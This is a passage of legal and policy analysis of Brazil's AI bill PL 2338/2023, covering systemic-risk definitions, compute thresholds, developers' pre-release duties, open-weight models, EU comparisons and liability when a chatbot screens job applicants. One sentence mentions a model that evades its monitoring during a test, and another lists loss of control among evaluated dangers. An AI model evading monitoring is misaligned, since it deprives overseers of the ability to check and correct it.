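Engineers estimate training computation as roughly six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction and about four more when training corrects it.

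Take a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

That is 20% above the EU's threshold, so the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it had stopped training at 8 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and the presumption would not apply. Users would probably notice almost no difference between the two versions.

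Neither figure has any legal effect in Brazil. The developer would have to assess how the model might affect people's rights, which depends heavily on who uses it and for what. A finding of no systemic risk would be hard to defend if 20 million Brazilians used the model as a free assistant for questions about health, debt and elections. The same finding would be reasonable if the developer supplied the model only to 40 engineering firms, which used it to translate manuals and search their archives. The EU's presumption treats the two cases alike, although the developer could argue for an exception in the second.

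Brazil's definition can also cover models that the EU's presumption misses. Suppose a companion app that a million teenagers talk to every night runs on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training that model takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fourteenth of the EU threshold, so the presumption would not apply and the Commission would have to justify designating such a small model. Under item XXX, the model's status would depend on effects such as the app's effects on adolescents' health. The weakness is that the company behind the app makes this assessment itself, and if it concludes that the effects are not significant, the bill does not clearly require it to report that conclusion to anyone.

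### Proposals to repair the definition

André Filipe Batista of Insper, a business school in São Paulo, took a proposal to the Chamber's hearing in July 2025. Batista (2025), in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*, left item XXX as it was and suggested three further definitions to stand beside it. They read as if borrowed from the regulation of medicines:

- An "adverse effect" would be an undesired, unintended or unexpected consequence of a system's use or operation that can harm rights or legitimate interests, even when people use the system as instructed.
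- A "limitation or contraindication" would be a situation in which the system is unsuitable because of its risks or technical limits.
- An "adverse event" would be a failure, unexpected behaviour or other occurrence that reveals a risk, even if no harm immediately follows.

Batista argued that this would make the law more predictable and reduce litigation. He warned that each authority could invent different requirements if the bill did not address the issue.

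The first definition would help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, because it covers the consequences of using a system as well as those of its operation. The phrase "even when people use the system as instructed" also implies that harm from other uses counts. The third definition comes closer than anything in the bill to describing a model that evades its monitoring during a test, but Batista did not connect it to the classification of systemic risk. His accompanying proposals would have companies monitor adverse effects and incidents as part of the algorithmic impact assessment, which applies to high-risk systems. The three definitions clarify the word "adverse", which was probably the part of item XXX that least needed it, but they don't specify how large an impact must be to count as significant, or who decides.

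Other contributors did not address the problem. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) reproduces item XXX unchanged, then adds definitions of data governance, data interoperability, data ecosystems and the data life cycle. The organisation also wants the law to define "vulnerable group", because the bill uses that term often but defines only "vulnerability", which could cause problems of interpretation. This reasoning applies more strongly to "systemic", because an entire list of duties depends on that term. A definition of vulnerable groups might still help here by giving a reason to treat effects on children or disabled people as significant even when fewer people suffer them.

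### The case for an open definition

Still, Brazil should not necessarily copy the 10^25 threshold into its statute, because a fixed number becomes outdated and can end up covering too few models or too many. Suppose developers need half as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability. The model in the example above took 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Equally capable models would take 6 × 10^24 a year later and 3 × 10^24 the year after that, so both would fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, as training budgets grow, ordinary models would cross the threshold, and the label would no longer distinguish the exceptional ones. Training computation also doesn't account for abilities a model gains afterwards from better tools or more time to work on each answer.

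IAB, the Brazilian lawyers' institute, made a broader form of this argument about the July 2024 draft. It warned that regulation can quickly become obsolete and wanted the law to govern the use of technology through general guidelines and principles. A definition based on effects suits that approach because it would also apply to whatever replaces today's models. Item XXX also doesn't require proof of intent. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) criticises the ban on systems built "with the purpose" of causing harm because a company's intention is subjective and hard to prove.

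The coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, also wants the high-risk list to stay open, arguing that technology is changing too fast for a closed one. The same argument could support the open definition of systemic risk, but that definition has none of the safeguards that the bill requires or CGI.br asks for when the high-risk list is expanded. Under the bill, additions to the list must meet the criteria in article 15 and follow a public consultation. CGI.br supports an open list only with objective criteria, parameters fixed by law, express technical reasons for any expansion, and enough time for companies to adapt.

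The authority could fill part of the gap by regulation. Article 33 lets it waive duties according to risk, so it might exempt every model below a certain amount of computation or number of users. That would make it clear to small firms whether they are exempt. But because Article 33 provides a power to waive duties rather than impose them, it does not as clearly allow the authority to declare that a particular model above that threshold carries systemic risk.

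A better fix would be to put criteria in the statute instead of a number, as article 15 does. They could include reach, tested capabilities, training computation, and the severity and probability of harm. The authority could then set presumptions by regulation and revise them as models change, and a developer could contest the result. This is close to the EU's arrangement, except that item XXX could still focus on effects and so cover the small companion app. The drawback is that it gives the regulator discretion, which senators had already tried to limit for the high-risk list. When Gomes kept that list open in December 2024, he also accepted part of an amendment by Mecias de Jesus that strengthened the authorities' duty to give reasons for adding to it. Deputies could attach the same duty to a decision that a model carries systemic risk.

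## What developers must do before releasing a model

Every developer of general-purpose or generative AI must begin with a preliminary assessment, which article 12 leaves optional for other kinds of AI. Under article 29, the developer must work out the expected levels of risk, including any potential systemic risk. It must also have "pertinent" documentation on the system's development, though the article doesn't list what that should contain.

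CGI.br sees preliminary assessment as a simple stage of product development in which the company compares its system with the banned and high-risk uses, perhaps following a template from the regulator. That would work well for a tool that ranks CVs, but it works badly for systemic risk, for which the bill has neither a list nor criteria. The Senate's record shows no correction of the mistaken cross-reference in article 29, so the bill probably reached the Chamber with the error.

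A developer also can't tell from its product plans whether a chatbot would help someone break into a hospital's network. It would have to test the chatbot to find out, and article 29 doesn't require tests. A company that spent an afternoon on its assessment could claim to have complied, and so could one that spent four months.

Neither company would have to send the result to anyone unless its system was high-risk or a sectoral authority asked for it. According to CGI.br, the EU is stricter about systems on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses. A company that considers such a system not to be high-risk must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. A similar register in Brazil would at least show the regulator which popular models their developers had found to pose no systemic risk.

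### Seven requirements for systems with systemic risk

If the system carries systemic risk, article 30 adds seven requirements, which the developer must meet before releasing it commercially.

| Item of article 30 | What a developer would produce | Reduce a risk or record it? |
|---|---|---|
| I. Model description | A document on the model's inputs, outputs and abilities | Record |
| II. Tests and analyses | Test reports, for example on how often the model helps with fraud | Record |
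| III. Remaining risks | A list of dangers the developer could not remove | Record |
| IV. Lawful data | An inventory of datasets, with the source and legal basis of each | Reduce, for privacy and copyright |
| V. Training-data summary | A public summary of what the developer trained the system on | Record, in public |
| VI. Energy and resources | Design decisions and measurements of energy, materials and waste | Reduce, for the environment |
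| VII. Technical documentation | Manuals and instructions for other firms in the chain | Record |

Only items IV and VI require the developer to address a risk, and neither covers how people might use the finished model.

Item II requires developers to "document" tests, so a developer that never checked whether its model helps with cyberattacks could argue that it has nothing to document. The better reading is that the tests are meant to identify and manage foreseeable risks, and can't do so if the developer skips the ones most likely to find problems. But item II applies only "as appropriate and technically feasible", and the article doesn't set a pass mark or forbid release after a bad result.

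Item III, which covers documenting "non-mitigable" risks, appears to come from the European Parliament's 2023 proposal for foundation models. That proposal required developers to show that they had reduced foreseeable risks and then to document the non-mitigable ones that remained. Brazil's drafters dropped the requirement to show risk reduction from this list in November 2024. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in one of every thousand answers. An extra check would cut this to one in ten thousand, but the developer leaves it out because it would slow the product down. On a literal reading, the developer wouldn't have to document this risk because it could have mitigated it, so the record would omit the risks that a regulator would most want to ask about.

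Item IV is much stricter. It lets the developer use "only" data collected and handled lawfully, under adequate data governance, and it specifically cites Brazil's data protection law and the bill's own copyright rules. Large language models learn from billions of web pages, many containing personal data, and nobody can check the legal basis for each page. Developers also usually can't remove a dataset's influence from a trained model without retraining it. If the item is read literally, a single unlawful dataset could keep a model off the market. An authority would more likely accept evidence of a sound process for choosing and filtering data, but the word "only" would help anyone challenging a release.

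Item V is the only item on the list that requires developers to publish a document, a summary of their training data. How useful the summary is will depend on the regulation that defines it. A phrase as vague as "public web pages and licensed books" could count unless the regulation requires more detail. The template that the European Commission issued in July 2025 asks for the top 10% of the internet domains from which a developer took data, measured by the amount of content, with a shorter list for small firms. Brazil's article 62 separately requires a published summary of the copyrighted works used in development. That duty applies with or without systemic risk, and article 62 protects trade secrets, which item V doesn't mention.

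Item VI also follows the European Parliament's 2023 wording closely. It requires developers to design the system using applicable *normas* to reduce energy use, resource use and waste. In European Portuguese EU texts, *normas* in this kind of phrase means technical standards, but a Brazilian lawyer might read it as legal rules. Either way, the item sets no baseline. The previous section's example was a model whose training took 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and draws one kilowatt, cooling included, then:

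(1.2 × 10^25) ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 3 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 8.3 million chip-hours

That comes to about 8.3 gigawatt-hours for the final training run. More efficient chips might halve the figure, but a developer can't tell from item VI whether either number is low enough.

Items I and VII are easier to meet. The EU's rules list what a model description must include, such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the licence, but item I has no such list. Item VII requires technical documentation and intelligible instructions so that other companies can understand how the system works. Article 32 separately requires developers to cooperate with firms that build on the model.

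### Is an algorithmic impact assessment also required?

In the committee text, article 25 requires an algorithmic impact assessment when a system or its use is high-risk, and article 30 doesn't mention the assessment. Some law-firm summaries say that systems with systemic risk also need one, but the text doesn't support this. Gomes also recorded that he had partly accepted ten amendments in order to remove "excessive" requirements about these assessments, so he probably didn't mean to extend them to a new class of systems.

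Senado Federal lists no later amendment that would have changed the answer, so the summaries appear to be wrong about the general rule.

Article 12 is the one provision under which a general model could still need an impact assessment before anyone puts it to a high-risk use. It lets the competent authority reclassify a system and "also" order an impact assessment, provided the authority gives reasons and hears the company first. From the wording, these seem to be two separate powers, so an authority worried about a widely used chatbot could try to order the assessment without classifying the chatbot as high-risk. The company would answer that article 25 limits impact assessments to high-risk systems, and a court could reasonably agree with either side.

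### Article 31 and the duty to reduce risks

Article 31 contains the main duty to reduce risks and covers commercial generative systems, whether or not they pose systemic risk. Before release, the developer must adopt measures to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information.

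A company about to sell an image generator can easily foresee that some customers will try to make fake nude images of classmates, forge receipts or fabricate photos of a candidate's arrest. To analyse those risks, it might hire people to attempt each misuse and count how often they succeed. To mitigate them, it might remove sexual images from the training data, refuse requests that name real people and scan each picture before showing it. It would then repeat the attempts to see whether the measures worked.

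The article doesn't prescribe any of these steps. It requires developers to guarantee that they have adopted measures, which is easier than guaranteeing a result, and it sets no limit on the remaining risk. Some measures also conflict with each other. For example, a generator that refuses every picture of a politician protects information integrity but blocks satire, and article 31 also requires the developer to protect freedom of expression.

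Article 31 demands more than article 30. Article 30 covers the riskiest systems but mostly requires paperwork, while article 31 requires developers of generative systems, including cartoon filters, to reduce risks. This makes little practical difference for a leading chatbot, which is covered by both articles, so its developer must reduce the risks and also record the tests and the risks that remain. The difference matters for general-purpose systems that generate nothing, such as a model that turns text into numbers for sorting and fraud detection. If such a model carried systemic risk, its developer would have to document foreseeable dangers to people, but this part of the bill would not require the developer to reduce them.

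Article 31 is probably also the bill's best tool against the most serious misuse. A model that helps someone develop a biological weapon threatens the right to life, and after years of public testing for this danger, no large developer could call it unforeseeable. The article's weakness is that a developer has to prove it took these measures only when a body in the SIA requests proof within a specific administrative proceeding. Nobody checks the measures before release, and the article doesn't require the developer to repeat them when it updates the model.

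The reference to information integrity may have changed after 3 December. The Brazilian news site Brasil de Fato quoted Senator Randolfe Rodrigues as saying that the rapporteur had deleted a "somewhat confusing" provision to reach agreement, and that this didn't harm the principle of information integrity. The Senate's record doesn't connect the deletion to article 31. Even if the deletion did affect the article, developers would still have to deal with risks to fundamental rights, a category that covers most fraud and sexual abuse but fits political disinformation less well.

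### Prohibited uses

Article 13 also requires developers of every kind of AI to take measures to curb the use of their systems for the purposes it bans. This duty does not depend on systemic risk or any commercial condition, and it is not limited to the period before release. The developer of a general-purpose model could meet it by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, writing the bans into its terms of use and closing the accounts of people who break them.

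The duty applies only to banned uses. Article 13 covers sexual material involving children but not sexual images of adults made without their consent, so developers have to deal with those images under article 31. CGI.br proposes a new ban on systems built to produce nudity or sexual content without the express consent of the person shown, and cites research that found women were more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes. The change would also require makers of general tools to curb this use, even though they didn't build the tools for it.

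CGI.br also wants to correct what it considers a drafting error. The duty refers to uses described in the article's *caput*, its opening part, but CGI.br says the uses are in item I and wants the duty to refer to that item instead. This change could do harm, because Brazilian drafters normally treat numbered items as part of the *caput*, so the present wording also covers items II to IV, on social scoring, autonomous weapons and live biometric identification. If the duty referred only to item I, the maker of a general vision model would no longer have to curb its use in autonomous weapons.

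Coalizão Direitos na Rede would delete the condition that a banned system must have a harmful "purpose", arguing that it removes the incentive to build strong safeguards into tools already on the market. Its proposed wording bans systems that "make possible" the production of child sexual abuse material, which brings back the problem the November 2024 draft created for makers of general image models. CGI.br's proposal to ban a system after repeated, proven failures seems more workable, because it gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards without requiring perfection.

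### Marking synthetic content

Developers have two main ways to add the marker that article 19 requires in synthetic content. They can attach a signed record to the file, which is precise, but many people will lose it by taking a screenshot. They can also put a faint statistical pattern into the pixels, sound or choice of words, which can survive copying but is less reliable in short texts and after heavy editing. The bill takes account of the state of the technology and directs the authority to provide free software for adding the marker, ideally built on a widely recognised international standard.

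Article 19 doesn't specify who must add the marker, because the subject of its sentence is "the AI system". The developer is the natural candidate because it controls the model's output.

CGI.br infers from article 19's place in the bill that the duty covers only high-risk systems. But the article has a special rule for art, culture and entertainment, where a mention in the credits or the file's metadata can be enough if there is no risk of spreading false information. None of the twelve high-risk uses is artistic, so this rule would be almost useless if the duty covered only high-risk systems. The article's position is also weak evidence of which systems it covers, because Gomes was evidently grouping these articles by theme. He moved a neighbouring article on synthetic content from number 24 to number 20 because it dealt with the same subject as article 19.

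The EU avoids the question by putting its duty to mark AI-generated content in a separate transparency article that covers generative systems at any risk level. The Chamber of Deputies could do the same by moving article 19 next to article 31.

### Open weights and release without profit

When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the numbers the model learned in training. Users can then run the model on their own computers and retrain it, and some will remove its safeguards. The developer can't cut off their access or recall the model.

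The bill has three rules on openness, and they don't fit together:

- Article 1 tells the SIA to create simplified regimes for "open and free standards and formats", unless they are high-risk.
- Article 73 repeats the instruction but also excludes anything covered by the section on general-purpose and generative AI.
- Article 30 applies its seven requirements even to systems supplied under free and open-source licences.

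A developer of an open general-purpose model would cite article 1, and the authority would cite article 73. The authority has the better case, since article 73 deals specifically with these models and is consistent with article 30. The phrase "standards and formats" in article 1 also describes a file type better than it describes a trained model's parameters.

Senator Mecias de Jesus's amendment 174 would have exempted open formats from the law unless they were high-risk. Gomes rejected it and pointed to the bill's broad exemption for research and development. That exemption doesn't solve the problem for open models, because it ends when the developer puts the model on the market. A Brazilian open model might still get lighter treatment for other reasons, since article 73 also provides simplified regimes for research, public-interest projects and national development.

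A bigger exception comes from the words "for commercial purposes", which appear in articles 30 and 31 but not in article 29. The bill doesn't define them. They can't mean only charging money, because free distribution counts as placing a system on the market under article 4. A free chatbot that attracts subscribers or sells advertising surely has a commercial purpose. A university that publishes a model for other researchers probably has none, so it would have to make the preliminary assessment but would not have to reduce the risks it found.

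Companies that give away model weights fall between commercial and non-commercial developers. A firm may charge nothing for a model but expect it to attract customers to its cloud service or weaken a competitor. If the authority treats both aims as commercial, article 30 covers most open models from large companies. If it looks only at the licence terms, a company could avoid having to document a model under article 30 by giving it away.

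The exception also causes problems for developers who build on an exempt model. Suppose a start-up builds a paid assistant on the university's model. Articles 30 and 31 can apply to the start-up because it is a developer with a commercial purpose, but it has no records of the original training data. It can test the finished assistant and add filters, but it depends on whatever the university chose to publish for the training-data summary.

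### Codes of practice and waivers

Developers can write and join codes of good practice to demonstrate that they comply with article 30. This gives codes more weight than the bill's general rule in article 40, which says membership may count as a sign of good faith when an authority sets a penalty. Since article 40 lets a company write a code on its own, a developer might try to prove its compliance by following its own rules. Article 33 guards against this by making the competent authority responsible for approving codes for general-purpose systems, but article 30 should state that only an approved code can demonstrate compliance.

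Article 33 also lets the authority simplify or waive any duty in articles 29 to 32, including the seven requirements for systems with systemic risk. This power doesn't cover the duties to curb banned uses and to mark synthetic content. The authority must consider the risk and the state of the technology, and work with the rest of the SIA. Even for a powerful model, though, waiving a duty could take less procedure than adding a minor use to the high-risk list, because article 33 doesn't require the public participation or impact analysis that article 16 requires for such additions.

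Article 67 offers start-ups and small companies some further relief. Sectoral authorities must set different criteria for them, taking into account the number of users affected and the impact on competition. A cartoon app with 900 users is a good candidate. But a general tool may not belong to any sector, and its maker then has to wait for the competent authority to act under article 33.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede accepts a lighter preliminary assessment for small companies but not lighter duties for their high-risk products. It argues that lighter duties would let large groups avoid their legal obligations by leaving small firms to develop risky products and then buying those firms. The same could happen with waivers for generative AI. Ending a waiver when the firm is sold, or when its product passes a certain number of users, would solve most of that problem.

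FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, says the current lack of a specific AI law creates legal uncertainty and asks for clear regulation. The bill would provide a specific law, but makers of small generative tools would face new uncertainty about waivers until the authority wrote its rules on them.

### What the EU requires of the same developers

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties. The article doesn't require developers to reduce the model's risks to the public, so Brazil's bill is stricter with the maker of an ordinary chatbot or a small image generator.

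Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that turns these duties into procedures. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but they must then show in some other way that they comply. Signatories examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, normally bring in independent evaluators, and report their findings to the Commission's AI Office.

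Suppose a laboratory finds, shortly before release, that its new model can break into hospital software without help. If the laboratory has signed the Code, it must compare the result with the risk limit it set earlier. If the risk is above that limit, it must add safeguards and test again, and it can't go ahead until the risk is acceptable. In Brazil, the laboratory would record the test under article 30 and take measures under article 31, but the law would not require it to decide whether the model was safe enough to release.

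The rules on incidents also differ. The Code gives companies two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten for a death. Article 42 of the Brazilian bill covers a similar range of events and applies to all AI, but it leaves the deadline to the sectoral authorities. The duty to report doesn't begin until they have set the deadline and the criteria for a serious incident.

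The only cybersecurity requirement in Brazil's bill is article 17's general duty to keep systems secure. The EU has a more specific rule because someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the filters and account checks around it. Brazil's regulator could interpret article 17 to cover the weights, but the bill doesn't require it to.

A company that already follows the Code would need little extra work to meet most of article 30, since it already has the test reports and much of the documentation. Brazilian developers that don't sell in Europe would have to produce these from scratch.

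### When the duties would begin

Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, but articles 13 and 29 to 33 would apply after 180 days. The committee text sets these dates in article 79, whose number has probably changed, because CGI.br refers to the later rule on online content as article 77. If the government published the law on 1 March 2027, for example, the timetable would be:

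| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The supervisory system, without its penalties; the summary of copyrighted works (art. 62) |
| 28 August 2027 | The bans and the duty to curb them (art. 13); the duties on general-purpose and generative AI (arts. 29 to 33) |
| 28 February 2029 | Content marking (art. 19), the general security duty (art. 17), incident reports (art. 42), high-risk duties and penalties (art. 50) |

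For 18 months, developers would have duties under articles 29 to 33 but would not face the bill's penalties for breaking them. They might have to mark synthetic content earlier than listed in the table, because marking it is an obvious way to reduce risks to information integrity under article 31.

The definitions in article 4 aren't among the provisions that take effect early, so the duties on systems with systemic risk would start a year and a half before the definition of systemic risk takes effect. Courts would no doubt consult the definition anyway, but deputies could fix this by adding articles 1 and 4 to the list of early provisions.

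The bill leaves unclear whether models already on sale when the duties begin must comply. Articles 30 and 31 apply "before" release, and article 4 defines placing on the market as the initial introduction to users. A developer could argue that an existing chatbot is exempt, and that replacing the model inside it only updates an old product. The EU addressed this by giving developers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

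## When a general model is put to a high-risk use

Articles 29 to 33 mostly bind a developer before it releases a model. The high-risk duties begin later, when somebody uses the model for a purpose listed in article 14, and the developer may never learn of that use.

In the CV-screening example, the software firm's tool sends each application, the job description and some instructions to the model company's language model through an API. The model returns a score and two lines of reasons, and the tool sorts the candidates by score. An employer in São Paulo uses the tool to cut 800 applications to 20 interviews.

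The tool is high-risk because article 14 lists the screening of job candidates. The list's entry on student admissions covers only systems that are a "determining factor" in the decision, but the entry on recruitment has no such condition.

### Who owes what

| Provision | Model company | Software firm | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 14 | Its model is not high-risk just because someone could use it for hiring | Its tool is high-risk | Its use of the tool is high-risk |
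| Art. 18 | Information, technical access and help for the other two | Logs, safety tests, measures against bias, information for the employer | Records, reliability tests, checks for discrimination |
| Art. 25 | Answers to requests for information; warnings about unexpected risks | Impact assessment before sale; warnings about unexpected risks | Possibly a share of the assessment; warnings about unexpected risks |
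| Art. 32 | Cooperation while it provides the service | None, unless other firms build on its tool | None |

The model company's position under article 18 is open to argument, but it makes more sense to treat the hiring tool as the system and the model as a component. Article 14 covers any AI system "employed" for recruitment, which could include the model itself because the tool uses it for that purpose. The model company would then be the developer of a high-risk system, with the full list of duties, and any API customer could change its legal status without telling it. Article 18 also supports the component reading because it matches each company's duties to its stage of the system's life and its knowledge of the project, and the model company knows nothing about the employer's vacancies. The company's argument would be weaker if it advertised the model to recruiters or published a ready-made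 template for ranking CVs.

The employer's duties are unclear because articles 18 and 25 are awkwardly drafted. Both address companies that put a system on the market, which an employer using a bought tool doesn't do. Article 18 can't be meant literally, because its list for deployers would then apply to hardly any deployers. The literal reading is more plausible for article 25. Under it, the software firm assesses the tool before selling it, and the employer doesn't have to do its own assessment. But the tool's effects depend heavily on how the employer uses it. An employer that interviews 20 of 800 applicants relies on the scores far more than one that interviews 400.

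A public employer, such as São Paulo's city government, would have extra duties under article 23. It would have to log who used the system, in which case and for what purpose, and publish its preliminary assessment. If the impact assessment found risks that the city could not eliminate or substantially reduce, it would have to stop using the system. Articles 18 and 25 contain no such rule for private employers.

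### What a rejected applicant can ask for

If the tool ranks an applicant 640th, Article 6 entitles her to an explanation, a challenge and a human review, but the Senate text is vaguer about the explanation than Pacheco's original bill. The original required details including the system's logic, its contribution to the decision, the data it processed and the criteria it applied. It also set a deadline of 15 days, or 30 in complex cases. The committee text requires only "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information and leaves the deadline to regulation.

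Explanations are a particular problem for tools built on language models. The tool can show the two lines of reasons that came with the score, but the model generated those too, and they may not describe what lowered the score. The model could write "limited experience in logistics" about someone it would have scored much higher under a different surname. A better method is to change one detail of the CV at a time and score it again. The software firm can do this cheaply through the API, but the bill doesn't require it.

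Article 6 also doesn't specify which company must answer. Article 9 requires companies in the high-risk chain to tell people how to exercise their rights, and article 10 lets the authority's guidelines set the conditions for exercising them against each company. In practice the applicant will write to the employer, probably the only company she has heard of. The employer may have to ask the software firm, which may have to ask the model company.

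Human review is easier to arrange because a recruiter can reread the CV, preferably before seeing the score. Article 8 separately requires supervision that lets people understand the system, interpret its results and intervene. A recruiter who opens only the top 20 files is not really supervising the rejection of the other 780 applicants.

FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* points out that article 20 of Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing. An employer can argue that this right doesn't apply because a recruiter approved the shortlist. The bill's article 6 is harder to avoid because it also covers recommendations and predictions. FIEMG accepts limiting the bill's stronger rights to high-risk uses because reviewing every automated decision would be expensive. The 2023 bill gave anyone affected by an AI system a right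 to an explanation, so an applicant's rights now depend much more on whether the employer's use is on the high-risk list.

### An employer with an ordinary chatbot

Suppose the employer doesn't buy a screening tool, and a recruiter instead pastes 60 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates. This is still a high-risk use because it is recruitment, but no software firm has tested or documented the chatbot for hiring.

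Under article 18, paragraph 5, a deployer or distributor counts as a system's developer if it substantially modifies the system or changes its purpose. The employer hasn't modified the chatbot, so it counts as the developer under this rule only if it has changed the chatbot's purpose.

The more sensible test of whether an employer that ranks CVs with a general-purpose chatbot has changed the chatbot's purpose is to compare what the maker offered with what the employer did. If the terms of use forbid hiring decisions, the employer has clearly changed the purpose. If the maker advertises the chatbot to human-resources departments, the employer has a good defence, and the maker starts to look like the developer of a hiring system. Most cases will fall between the two. The employer could instead argue that ranking CVs is not a change of purpose, because the bill defines a general-purpose system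 as one that can serve purposes for which nobody specifically developed it. But that argument would make the rule useless for the systems that are easiest to repurpose.

Three amendments, all submitted on 2 December 2024 according to Senado Federal, would have settled the matter in the employer's favour. Senators Mecias de Jesus (number 175), Izalci Lucas (181) and Efraim Filho (196) proposed that a company's role should change only when there are substantial or structural changes to the system. Gomes rejected the amendments the next day because a new purpose can change the risk.

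He was right about the risk. If the amendments had passed, nobody would have had a developer's duties for the employer's use of the chatbot in hiring, because its maker had not built a hiring tool and the employer had not altered it. The employer would still have had a deployer's duties, so applicants would have had some protection. But he explained only why someone should take on the extra duties, not whether the employer can carry them out.

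The bill also has no rule on whether responsibility passes from the original developer to a company that turns its system into a high-risk one, so the chatbot's maker and the employer could each claim that the other is responsible. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that does this to a general-purpose system becomes its provider, the Act's term for a developer. The original provider no longer has that role for the new use but must still supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

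### Can the employer do a developer's job?

The employer can meet the duty to log the system's operation by saving every prompt and answer. It can also test for bias without access to the model's internals. The duty to keep records for the deployer has little effect when the developer and deployer are the same company.

For example, it could take 400 CVs and make a copy of each, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's. It would then ask the chatbot to choose the stronger of each pair, varying which came first. With no bias, each version should win about 200 times. The standard deviation is:

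√(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10

By chance alone, the men's total would therefore fall between 180 and 220 about 95% of the time. A total of 240 would be four standard deviations above the average and very hard to attribute to chance.

The test would reveal the bias but not its cause, and the employer can't retrain the model or search its training data for the source. It can delete the names, though schools, sports and gaps in employment may still suggest a candidate's sex. It can also stop using the chatbot for hiring, which may be the sensible choice for a company that recruits six people a year.

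A more serious difficulty is that the chatbot's maker can replace the model overnight, making the employer's results out of date. Article 26 requires an updated impact assessment after significant changes, but the employer has to know about them first. Ordinary chatbot users usually have less control over this than API customers, who can often pin a particular version of a model.

Article 18 reduces the burden somewhat because it requires only "reasonable efforts" and takes into account how much a company knows about the system. That is fair to a small employer, but it could also reward one that never asked about the system. The authority would need to consider what a company could easily have found out, as well as what it knew.

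It is also unclear whether anyone must do an impact assessment in the chatbot case. Even if paragraph 5 makes the employer a developer, article 25 still applies only to companies that introduce a system or put it on the market. The chatbot's maker put it on the market, but not for hiring. The authority could argue that the employer introduced a new system to its own recruiters, but that stretches the article's wording. Deputies could fix this by adding "or put into use" to article 25.

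### How much must the model company share?

Article 32 requires a model company to cooperate for as long as it provides and supports the service. This cooperation must make it possible to reduce risks adequately and respect the rights in the law. The software firm in the first example clearly benefits, but the employer with a chatbot subscription probably doesn't, because it isn't building a service on the model.

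Both can use two other provisions. Article 18, paragraph 3 requires everyone in a system's chain to give the others the information, technical access and help they can reasonably expect and need to meet their high-risk duties. Article 25 lets a company request what it needs for an impact assessment. These provisions are more specific than article 32, but they both protect trade secrets.

Gomes limited article 32 to "the extent of their participation" to clarify what each company is responsible for. The limit could reasonably mean that a model company answers questions about its model but not about the screening tool's instructions or the employer's vacancies. A company would have a weaker case for claiming that it owes only a little help because it supplied one component among many. If the model produces the scores, its maker's part in them is large, even if the software firm pays only a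 few hundred reais a month for the API.

Trade secrecy is probably a defence under article 32, though the software firm could argue otherwise because the article doesn't mention it. Article 2 makes the protection of trade secrets one of the foundations of the law, and it would be odd if a company could refuse a request under article 18 but had to grant the same request under article 32. But the omission suggests that the company can't refuse outright just by declaring everything secret.

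The provisions would give the software firm some of what it needs:

| Information the software firm needs | Would the bill provide it? |
|---|---|
| Instructions and known limits of the model | Yes, in general terms |
| Bias tests on Brazilian CVs | Only if the model company has run them, or if "help" includes running new ones |
| Notice that the model is about to change | Probably, as part of cooperation, but no article requires it expressly |
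| Whether the company keeps the CVs or trains on them | Yes, with support from data protection law |
| Detailed contents of the training data | Probably not, because of trade secrecy |

The missing training data may matter less to the software firm than test results and advance notice of changes. Even with a complete list of several billion web pages, the firm couldn't tell how the model treats an applicant from the outskirts of São Paulo. A company can usually share test results and notice of changes without revealing how it built the model, so the authority could require both and leave most trade secrets alone.

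The EU's AI Act lists the minimum information that the provider of a general-purpose model must give to firms that build on it, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input formats and training data. The list doesn't include bias tests for particular uses, so copying it into Brazil's bill would only partly help a firm that sells hiring software.

A developer that releases an open-weight model and has no further involvement isn't providing or supporting a service, so its duty to cooperate under article 32 may end almost immediately. The software firm can partly make up for this by inspecting and retraining the model itself. Article 18, paragraph 3 could still apply, but the help "reasonably" expected from a university that gave its model away may be very limited.

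### Is the model only "intermediary technology"?

A model company might seek article 14's exemption for intermediary technology and narrow procedural tasks. It could argue that its model is an intermediary, because the software firm gives it instructions and the employer uses its output to make the decision.

The argument fails in the recruitment case because the exemption covers only technology that doesn't influence the result, and the model's scores determine whose CV a recruiter reads.

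The argument is stronger when the model only reformats text, but translation is harder to classify. A model that translates a Bolivian nurse's CV into Portuguese can lose her an interview by rendering "head nurse" as "nursing assistant". Summaries carry the same risk because summarizing requires choosing what to leave out. The authority should consider whether mistakes in the task could plausibly change the result, not whether the task sounds clerical.

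The exemption applies to a particular use. If the employer's use qualifies, everyone in the chain is exempt from the high-risk duties for that use. If it doesn't, the model company can't claim a separate exemption by describing its model as infrastructure. It has little reason to try, since it can already argue that it didn't develop the hiring tool. Even if such a claim succeeded, the company would still have its duties under articles 29 to 32.

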